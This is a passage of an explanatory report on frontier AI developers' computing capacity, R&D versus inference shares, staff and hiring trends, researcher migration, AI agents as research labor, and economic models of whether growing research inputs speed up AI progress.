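| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
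| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI derived Anthropic's inference costs from a reported gross margin of 40%. At that margin, serving customers would have cost 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, partly because it doesn't know the exact accounting behind them.

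The developers with the most customers use the smallest share of their computing power for R&D. Z.ai's revenue in those six months was only $27 million, so it needed few chips to serve customers.

As a developer gains customers, its R&D compute can grow more slowly than its fleet:

growth of R&D compute = growth of the fleet × (new R&D share ÷ old R&D share)

OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5 times in 2025, but its R&D compute grew less, because the share used for R&D fell to about 50%. Epoch AI says only that the share was higher in 2024. If it was 70%, R&D compute grew 3.2 times. Even if OpenAI had used every chip for R&D in 2024, its R&D compute would have more than doubled, to almost 900,000 H100e.

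Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times its level a year earlier, so its inference costs have probably risen steeply too. Its R&D compute cost about $1 billion a quarter in 2025. If R&D still took 40% of its computing budget in the third quarter of 2026, it would have cost about $4 billion. The share would have to fall to about 10% for R&D compute spending to return to its 2025 level, although each dollar now buys less compute because rental prices have risen.

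Google doesn't publish how much compute DeepMind has for R&D. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a cost category it describes as mainly shared AI research, compared with OpenAI's total R&D expenses of $19 billion. Google also pays less for computing capacity because it uses its own TPUs and doesn't have to cover an outside cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI sees this as weak evidence that DeepMind had around 1 million H100e for R&D, slightly more than OpenAI.

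R&D and inference are also becoming harder to separate. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents to write code, and Epoch AI found that this use, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. These agents run finished models, so their computing counts as inference even though it contributes to research. If this use keeps growing, a rising inference share may no longer mean that less computing power goes to research.

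### Experiments and final training runs

Developers use R&D compute for much more than training the models they release. Researchers first test changes to a model's design, data or training method on smaller models, and many of these changes don't work. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other developers.

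Disclosed chip counts fit this pattern. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, which took about twice as many operations as training GPT-4. It later used 32,000 H100s for Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model that it never released. Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, and its frontier AI teams had the equivalent of around 248,000 H100s at the end of 2024. Its largest disclosed run therefore used only about an eighth of those teams' capacity at any one time.

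Epoch AI estimates that the number of operations in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, about as fast as OpenAI's fleet and faster than the world's stock of chips.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the largest training runs | 4–5 times | until early 2025 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 4.1 times | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
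| Capacity of the five developers | 4.2 times | 2025 |
| H100e sold worldwide to date | 3 times | 2025 |

The periods barely overlap because, since early 2025, developers have published little about the training of their closed models (those whose weights they keep private).

OpenAI seems to have had enough chips to keep up with the trend. At growth of 4.5 times a year, a model released three years after GPT-4 would take 2.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train, 91 times GPT-4's 2.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If OpenAI's roughly 900,000 H100e of R&D compute ran at a third of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform 3.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and finish this run in about 76 days. Using 8-bit numbers could halve that time.

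Seventy-six days is about a fifth of a year, so OpenAI could have trained such a model and still used most of its R&D compute for experiments. This would become harder if serving customers took up more of its chips. If training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year but R&D compute grew only 3-fold, the largest run would need about a third of a year's R&D compute after one year and almost half after two.

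## Staff numbers, hiring and the movement of researchers

Developers need people to decide which experiments to run on their chips. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT, and about 4,500 in March 2026. Its computing capacity grew much faster than its staff. Staff totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and developers rarely say how many of their employees do research.

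### Staff growth since 2023

| Developer | Date | Staff | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Press report |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | Press report |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Unnamed insiders |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (plan) | about 8,000 | Unnamed insiders |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Press report |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | about 300 | Press report |
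| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 | Company filing |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | about 5,300 | Company filing |
| Google DeepMind | Second half of 2025 | about 6,700 | Outside estimate |

The 2023 figures come from The Information, a technology news outlet. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from the Financial Times, which cited two unnamed people, according to *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026). Anthropic's latest figures are the most reliable, because the company had to publish them when it sold shares. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported them from the filing.

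From the first count to the latest, the two companies' staff grew by these yearly factors:

OpenAI: (4,500 ÷ 375)<sup>1/3.1</sup> = 2.2 times a year

Anthropic: (5,300 ÷ 85)<sup>1/3.75</sup> = 3.0 times a year

In 2025, Epoch AI's data implied that staff numbers were growing 1.7 times a year at OpenAI and 3 times at Anthropic. Another 2025 estimate, based mostly on counts from market-research firms, gave 2.0 times for OpenAI, 2.4 for Anthropic and 1.4 for Google DeepMind. The newer figures agree with Epoch AI's data on Anthropic but show faster growth at OpenAI than either estimate.

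Anthropic's staff growth has slowed slightly, from 3.3 times a year in 2023 and 2024 to 2.7 times a year since then. OpenAI plans to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, which would mean growing 2.1 times a year, in line with the existing trend.

DeepMind's staff growth is harder to interpret. Google created the present division in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, and later moved the team behind the Gemini app into it. Such transfers raise DeepMind's staff count without adding anyone to Google. Epoch AI also warns against comparing the division directly with OpenAI, because many of OpenAI's employees do support work that people elsewhere in Google do for DeepMind.

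### Why the counts disagree

Market-research firms estimate that OpenAI had about 7,400 employees in the second half of 2025. But it reportedly had 4,500 in March 2026, and at the growth rate above, it would have had only 3,000 to 3,500 in the second half of 2025, less than half the firms' estimate.

These firms rarely explain their methods in full, but many rely on online professional profiles. Counts based on profiles can include contractors, people who have left without updating their page, and people who exaggerate their ties to a famous company. They also miss employees who have no profile. Press reports depend on insiders, who may round a number or give an old one. Epoch AI uses company statements and press reports, looks for counts of full-time permanent staff, and rates each figure "Confident" or "Likely".

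Profiles seem to give a more accurate headcount for Anthropic. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, which uses public professional data, gives 4,747 employees for 2026 and 1,929 for 2025. The 2026 count is 10% below the figure in Anthropic's filing, but if Revelio Labs counted in August, the company's growth since then would explain the entire gap.

The filing also allows a check on the 2025 count. Anthropic reported revenue of $1.4 million per employee for the twelve months to September 2025. Its revenue was about $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and probably a few hundred million dollars in the last quarter of 2024. Dividing the total by $1.4 million gives roughly 2,000 employees, close to Revelio Labs' figure.

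### How many employees are researchers

Job postings provide some evidence of what kinds of people the companies are hiring. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the openings listed in early March 2026 for Epoch AI:

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
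| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales was the largest category at both companies. Much of the increase came from technical staff who don't develop new models, such as engineers who help customers build AI into their businesses.

If researchers make up a smaller share of new employees than of existing ones, their number grows more slowly than total staff. Let *s* be researchers' present share of staff, *h* their share of net hiring and *g* the growth of the whole company. The number of researchers then grows by a factor of

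1 + (*g* − 1) × *h* ÷ *s*

Suppose that 30% of OpenAI's employees are initially researchers, that the company grows by a factor of 2.1 in a year, and that 7% of the people it adds are researchers. The number of researchers would grow by a factor of only 1.26. If researchers were initially 15% of staff, the factor would be 1.5.

This calculation probably understates the growth of research staff. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing for a research engineer can lead to ten hires or none. Companies also approach well-known researchers without advertising a job. Many people in other categories contribute to research too. For instance, OpenAI had 21 openings related to its own chips, and Anthropic was hiring people to build the simulated environments in which it trains models.

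Job titles don't help much either. About 80% of Anthropic's engineers are called "Member of Technical Staff" whatever their seniority, according to BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires*, an analysis of 1,680 résumés. Of the 1,680 engineers, 539 joined before 2025, 686 in 2025 and 455 in 2026 up to June. The group therefore grew about 2.3 times in 2025, while Anthropic's total staff grew about 2.7 times. The true gap may be larger, because the analysis leaves out engineers who had already left, and omitting those who joined before 2025 makes the group's growth look faster than it was.

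The 1,680 engineers equal roughly 40% of Anthropic's likely staff in mid-2026. But résumés are an incomplete source, and many of these engineers maintain computing systems or build products. Only 13.7% of them have a doctorate. OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, counting everyone in its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. In August 2025 OpenAI reportedly gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, a third of its staff at the time, so 1,000 is a plausible upper limit for the number who were doing AI research in the narrow sense.

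### Computing capacity per employee

Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity by OpenAI's staff count gives its capacity per employee. The staff numbers below for the end of 2024 and 2025 are interpolated between reported counts, assuming steady growth.

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | Staff | H100e per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 H100e | 770 | 134 |
| 2024 | 386,000 H100e | about 1,800 | 214 |
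| 2025 | 1,743,000 H100e | about 3,800 | 459 |

Capacity per employee grew 3.4 times in two years, or about 1.8 times a year. Renting 459 H100e for a year would cost about $6 million at $1.50 per H100e per hour, a typical price for a long contract in 2025. Anthropic had a similar amount per employee at the end of 2025, about 470 H100e (1,190,000 H100e for roughly 2,500 employees), up from about 220 a year earlier.

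These results depend heavily on the staff count. If OpenAI had really employed 7,400 people at the end of 2025, each would have had only about 235 H100e.

For research, the more useful figure is R&D compute per researcher. It grew faster than capacity per employee if researchers' share of staff fell, and more slowly if the share of chips used for R&D fell. Both probably happened at OpenAI. Suppose that R&D's share of computing fell from 70% to 50% and researchers' share of staff from 40% to 25%. R&D compute per researcher would then have grown by

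3.4 × (50 ÷ 70) ÷ (25 ÷ 40) = 3.9 times

These shares are only illustrative, but under a wide range of assumptions each researcher had far more computing power at the end of 2025 than two years earlier. Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the separate question of whether more chips can make up for fewer researchers.

### The wider pool of AI researchers

The frontier developers employ only a small fraction of the people who work on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, counts "AI authors and inventors" using data from the company Zeki, which identifies people from visible work such as research papers, datasets and models.

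| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 |
| India | 50,460 | – |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 110 |

The 21 countries in the data have about 523,000 such people, 42% of them in the United States. Even if every employee of OpenAI and Anthropic were a researcher, their combined staff would equal only about 2% of the 523,000.

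But this is a count of people who have used or developed AI in some visible way, and few of them could lead the training of a frontier model. Healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialties. The data also leave out China, which is a serious gap because China publishes more AI papers than any other country. It produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Some of the most important researchers may also be hard to find, because frontier developers keep much of their work secret.

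Conference submissions measure research activity rather than the number of researchers. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, grew 27% a year, from about 10,400 in 2022 to 21,600 in 2025. The number of authors could have grown faster or more slowly, since one person can submit several papers and one paper can have dozens of authors. AI tools also make papers quicker to write. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. If AI research is changing similarly, submissions will become an even worse guide to the number of researchers.

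New doctorates are a better measure of how many people receive long research training. Universities in the United States and Canada awarded roughly 2,000 computer science doctorates a year in the early 2020s, only some of them in AI. The number of graduates responds slowly to demand because a doctorate often takes five years or more. Many of the students who graduated in 2026 therefore started before ChatGPT existed.

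Anthropic added about 4,400 employees between the end of 2024 and September 2026. It could hardly have grown that fast if every new hire had needed a doctorate. Only about one in seven of the engineers in BestHub's analysis has one, so the company can draw on the much larger supply of experienced software engineers.

### From universities to companies and between companies

Many researchers have moved from universities to companies. In 2011, around 41% of people with new AI doctorates in North America took jobs in industry, and around 41% took jobs in academia. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% stayed in academia. Companies pay more and also have the chips. Of the 95 notable AI models that the AI Index counted for 2025, companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one.

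A professor who joins OpenAI adds to the staff of a frontier developer but not to the number of AI researchers in the world. The table shows how different moves affect the two totals.

| Move | Frontier developers' research staff | AI researchers worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| A graduate takes a first job in AI research at Anthropic | +1 | +1 |
| A physicist retrains and joins Google DeepMind | +1 | +1 |
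| A professor of AI joins OpenAI | +1 | 0 |
| An OpenAI researcher moves to Meta | 0 | 0 |
| An OpenAI researcher founds a small AI company | −1 | 0 |

When researchers change jobs, it can affect research even if their total number stays the same. A professor who joins a company may get access to hundreds of times as many chips, and a researcher who changes companies brings knowledge of which methods worked at the old one. But the old team loses time while it finds a replacement, and a university that loses a professor may train fewer new researchers.

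Frontier developers hire from each other, but this seems to be a minor source of staff. BestHub found that about 94 of the 1,680 Anthropic engineers in the résumé analysis, or 6%, came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Google as a whole and other large technology companies supplied many more. Most of the engineers therefore increased the combined staff of the frontier developers, though some had surely worked on AI before.

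Anthropic's technical hiring has also shifted away from junior staff, who fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff after early 2025, according to figures that Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes from a company study. That study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that the shift coincided with the rapid spread of AI agents and that hiring managers now put more weight on independence and judgment.

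The fall in the junior share means that a larger share of Anthropic's new technical employees have already worked elsewhere. The median engineer in BestHub's analysis has 12.2 years of experience. The number of juniors Anthropic hires may not have fallen, because total hiring has risen so much. But if other developers also prefer experienced people, fewer beginners will get the training they need to become senior researchers in the 2030s.

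### Meta's hiring campaign and the price of researchers

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few people in senior roles had received offers of that size and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses.

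Meta had reportedly hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers by August, when it paused hiring in the division. At least two of them had already returned to OpenAI. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, leaving just under 3,000 people. The campaign's best-known recruits were about 2% of the division. Most had moved from one frontier developer to another, so the campaign is better evidence of what Meta would pay for particular people than of growth in research labor.

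Companies have also found a way to hire a whole team without buying its employer. The larger company pays to license the smaller one's technology, and the smaller company's founders and many of its researchers join the larger one at the same time.

| Deal | Date | Reported payment | People who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and most of about 70 staff |
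| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Two co-founders and about 30 others |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive and about 40 others |

The payment for Character.AI comes to more than $80 million per person who moved. Much of the money went to investors and to staff who stayed, and it also covered the technology, so the figure doesn't measure what the people who moved were paid. Such deals can close much faster than a takeover, which competition authorities may review for months, but they don't always avoid a review. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, then cleared it.

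Researchers also leave large developers to start their own companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. A new company usually has far fewer chips per researcher than the one its founders left, so the move may slow their work at first. This can change within a few years, as it did at Anthropic. Researchers also often leave start-ups for large developers. Two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, for example, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

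EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% from about $540 million a year earlier. If Anthropic had an average of 3,300 employees in those six months, the average cost per employee was about $950,000, or $1.9 million a year. The same calculation for the first half of 2025, with about 1,240 employees, gives a little under $900,000 a year.

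The cost per employee thus roughly doubled, mainly because of stock-based pay, which accounted for $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion increase in total staff costs. Cash pay accounted for $510 million. The accounting cost of shares depends on the company's value when it grants them, and Anthropic's value rose very fast. In the same six months, the company spent 2.8 times as much on computing and infrastructure as on employees.

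### Movement between countries

The AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. Its detailed figures are for net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures. Net flow to the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

The figures are averages over twelve months, and the values for 2025 are all multiples of one-twelfth, so they are almost certainly people per month. The yearly totals would then be:

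| Country | Net flow per month, 2025 | Net flow per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +26.0 | +312 |
| United Kingdom | +5.2 | +62 |
| Saudi Arabia | +3.1 | +37 |
| Germany | −2.4 | −29 |
| Canada | −7.1 | −85 |
| India | −16.9 | −203 |

At its peak, net migration added about 3,900 AI researchers a year to the United States, equal to 1.8% of the AI authors and inventors in the country today. In 2025 the United States still attracted more AI researchers than it lost, but the net gain was only 0.14% of that total.

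Net flow can fall because fewer people arrive or because more leave, and the published figures don't separate the two. Zeki finds people through their work, so it may never record the moves of an important group, students who come to the United States before publishing anything. It may also record recent moves late, which would make the 2025 figure too low.

Migration mostly moves researchers from one country to another, so a fall in arrivals to the United States reduces the number of researchers there much more than the number worldwide. It could still affect the pace of research if people who would have joined a frontier developer in California stay somewhere with fewer chips. But a developer can open an office abroad and let them use the same data centers.

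### AI agents as added labor

Since 2025, AI agents that write code, run experiments and look for errors have given developers another source of research labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, total agent running time in the company's research organization was below total human working time. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, counting eight hours of running time as a day. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive agents across Anthropic ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. The two ratios cover different groups of employees and different kinds of agent, so they don't show that Anthropic uses agents twice as much as OpenAI.

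An hour of agent time is not necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's. If it is worth a fraction *q*, then 3.1 agent workdays per human workday multiply the total labor by

1 + 3.1 × *q*

At *q* = 0.1 the result is 1.3, and at *q* = 0.5 it is 2.6. *q* must vary greatly between tasks. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily for code, technical help and monitoring training runs, but very little for high-level planning.

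OpenAI also calculated how much its researchers' use of agents would cost at the prices it charges customers. By mid-August, the median researcher's use came to more than $600 a day, and that of a researcher at the 90th percentile came to more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day is $1.75 million, about what an average Anthropic employee costs in a year.

Emberson estimated the monthly doubling in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Epoch AI, October 2026) by fitting trend lines that can change slope at a "breakpoint", so the estimate describes only the most recent period. A year at that rate would multiply use by 4,096 and bring the median researcher's use to about $2.5 million a day, so the rate can't last long.

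The growth was also uneven. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described OpenAI's chart for the median researcher, which rises from about $50 a day in April to $150 in June, stays almost level into July and then climbs to around $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that staff got access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump came from a single event, and later months may look quite different.

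Cost is a poor measure of the work that agents do. OpenAI's list prices include a profit margin, so they overstate what the agents cost the company. If researchers switch to a model that costs twice as much per token, their measured use doubles even if the agents do the same work. Agents can also do twice as much work with no change in measured use if OpenAI halves its prices.

Counting tokens avoids the problem of prices. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. The rapid growth is therefore not just a result of higher prices. But token counts don't measure useful work either. An agent that tries ten wrong solutions before it finds the right one generates more tokens than an agent that succeeds on its first try, and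 a researcher may run several agents on the same problem and keep only the best result.

A budget of $600 a day would rent between five and six H100e around the clock at the $4.50 per H100e per hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX, or about 17 at the $1.50 rate of a long contract. OpenAI had about 459 H100e per employee at the end of 2025, so the median researcher's agents still used only a small part of the company's capacity.

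Agents also take up researchers' time. In the six months before OpenAI's report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. At Anthropic, even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the company can get from its agents, and employees have started building tools to monitor the agents. A tenfold rise in spending on agents could therefore produce much less than ten times as much finished research.

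## The argument that growing inputs speed up progress

The leading developers' computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year, and staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic have grown two to three times a year. A common argument concludes that AI progress must speed up as a result:

1. More chips allow larger training runs and more experiments.
2. More researchers find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computation.
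3. Larger training runs and better algorithms multiply each other's effects.
4. AI progress therefore speeds up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats AI capability as depending on "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the computation used in training grows 4.5 times a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 13.5 times a year. That is very fast, but the rate is the same every year. Progress speeds up only if the inputs start to grow faster, or if AI systems do part of the research themselves.

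Most people who expect a large acceleration assume that AI will do research. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, projects superintelligence by the end of the decade, according to the summary in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The essay expects this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower change, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what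 we should do next* (2026).

### A model of research

Economists often describe research with a model named after the economist Chad Jones. For AI, the model relates algorithmic efficiency, *A*, to research input, *R*:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

Research input combines researchers with the computing capacity they use for experiments, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures the returns to added research input. Doubling the input doubles the growth rate if *λ* is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if *λ* is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as *A* grows. If *β* is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate that the same research input produces.

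Let *a* be the growth rate of *A* and *r* the growth rate of *R*. Both are continuous rates, meaning the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so a quantity that doubles each year has a rate of ln 2, or 0.69. Taking logarithms of the equation gives

ln *a* = ln *θ* + *λ* ln *R* − *β* ln *A*

Differentiating with respect to time gives

growth rate of *a* = *λr* − *βa*

If *a* is small, the right side is positive and progress speeds up. If *a* is large, the right side is negative and progress slows down, because ideas get harder faster than research input grows. Either way, *a* moves toward the value at which the right side is zero:

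*a* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × *r*

Steady exponential growth of research input therefore leads to steady progress, however fast the input grows.

For example, suppose *λ* and *β* are both 1 and research input has doubled every year for a long time. Algorithmic efficiency then doubles every year too. If research input starts to quadruple every year, *r* rises from ln 2 to ln 4, which is twice as much, so the long-run growth rate of *A* also doubles. The change takes a few years:

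| Years after the change | Growth of *A*, as a yearly factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 3.9 |
| Long run | 4.0 |

Anyone measuring progress in the first two years would see a clear acceleration, but it would soon level off.

A single jump in research input speeds up progress only temporarily. If research input rose tenfold overnight and then returned to its old growth rate, progress would at first be ten times as fast, then slow to its old rate as ideas became harder to find. Algorithms would end up ten times as efficient as they would have been without the jump.

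### How fast ideas become harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years because the industry kept adding researchers. Research input grew about 18-fold over roughly four decades, so it doubled about every ten years. Chip density doubled five times as often, so *λ*/*β* was about 5.

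In the Epoch AI article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill made a similar estimate for language models using OpenAI's growth after ChatGPT. They weighted computing at 0.67 and staff at 0.33 because they think about two-thirds of research spending goes to computing.

| Quantity | Continuous growth rate | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 1.3 | 3.7 |
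| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Research input (weighted average) | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives a *λ*/*β* of 0.96. By this estimate, the same gain in efficiency requires a far larger increase in research input for language models than it did for chips. Language models still improve faster because developers increase research input so quickly.

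The estimate leaves out universities and other companies, whose ideas OpenAI also uses. Their research input has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so the true ratio may be higher. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress. When they used the number of published papers as research input, their central estimates were above 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but the uncertainty was very wide. Paper counts have their own flaws. For example, the residual connection, an important part of today's language models, drew heavily on computer vision research, which a count of language papers misses.

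Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that over a much longer period AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. They explain the gap with a formula that gives computing an exponent of 0.2 and researchers 0.8, based on the share of research organizations' output that goes to staff. With an exponent of 0.2, computing that doubles every two years would by itself double research output every ten years.

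Performance on AI benchmarks improved faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years in the paper's index. One likely reason is that AI's share of all computing rose, whereas it is constant in the model. For instance, Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. The weight of 0.2 is also much too low for today's frontier developers, which spend more on chips than on staff. But the record fits the model's main result, since most of the measures grew at roughly constant rates for long periods while computing resources grew exponentially.

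### Scaling laws

Experiments on training point the same way. Developers measure a language model's errors in predicting text by its loss. As they use more computation, the loss falls along a smooth curve, the scaling law:

loss = *E* + *k* × *C*<sup>−*x*</sup>

Here *C* is the computation used in training, *k* and *x* are constants, and *E* is the error that remains however much computation a developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an *x* of 0.093 for transformers, the design behind today's language models. They cite other studies with values from 0.092 to 0.154 and attribute some of the difference to training data.

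Because the exponents are so small, each gain takes much more computation. The table shows how much more a developer needs to reduce the avoidable part of the loss, the part above *E*.

| Cut in avoidable loss | Computation needed at *x* = 0.093 | Computation needed at *x* = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 20% | 11 times | 4.3 times |
| 50% | about 1,700 times | 90 times |

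Each further 10% cut in the avoidable loss requires multiplying computation by the same factor, so training runs whose computation grows 4.5-fold a year reduce that loss by a steady 13% to 21% a year. Reducing it faster requires faster growth in computation or better algorithms.

Loss measures usefulness only indirectly. A small reduction in loss may let a model complete a task it used to fail, so useful abilities can appear in bursts while loss falls smoothly. The scaling law also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress has come from later training that teaches models to reason through problems.

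### Whether researchers can replace chips

Developers may be able to make up for a shortage of computing capacity with more researchers, or the reverse. A larger staff could design experiments more carefully and learn more from each. But if every good idea needs a large test, the extra researchers will have to wait for chips.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With *K* for research computing, *L* for research labor and *w* for the weight of computing, a common formula for research input is

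*R* = [*w* × *K*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *w*) × *L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

If *σ* is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and research input can grow without limit even when the number of chips stays fixed. If *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and fixed chips put a ceiling on research input no matter how many researchers a developer adds. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup> times today's level:

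| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible research input with today's chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Small differences in *σ* have large effects once labor becomes abundant. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. Estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between 2 and about 100.

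Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the choices of AI developers. They collected data on staff, wages, computing prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The method assumes that developers keep their research costs as low as possible. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, they should then use more computing per employee, and the size of this response reveals *σ*:

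ln(*K* ÷ *L*) = *σ* × ln(wage ÷ price of computing) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labor was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a developer would use about six times as much computing per employee if wages doubled relative to computing prices.

But researchers who work on larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, replacing *K* with the number of frontier-size experiments a company could run, which is its research computing divided by its training computing. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

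The results are so different because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-size experiment became more expensive. Developers spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing over the same period. Spending a larger share on something suggests that it can replace labor if its price fell, but that labor can't replace it if its price rose.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they used a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research computing was always one-third of training computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more computing for experiments than for training that year.

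The assumption is especially damaging to the estimate of −0.10 because it makes the number of frontier-size experiments constant by definition. Once the calculation also controls for the size of training runs, prices can explain only staff numbers.

Researchers' guesses fall between the two estimates. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers spoke to five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that every copy thought 30 times as fast. Research labor would rise 900-fold, while computing capacity kept growing as before. The researchers thought AI progress might then be 2 to 20 times as fast.

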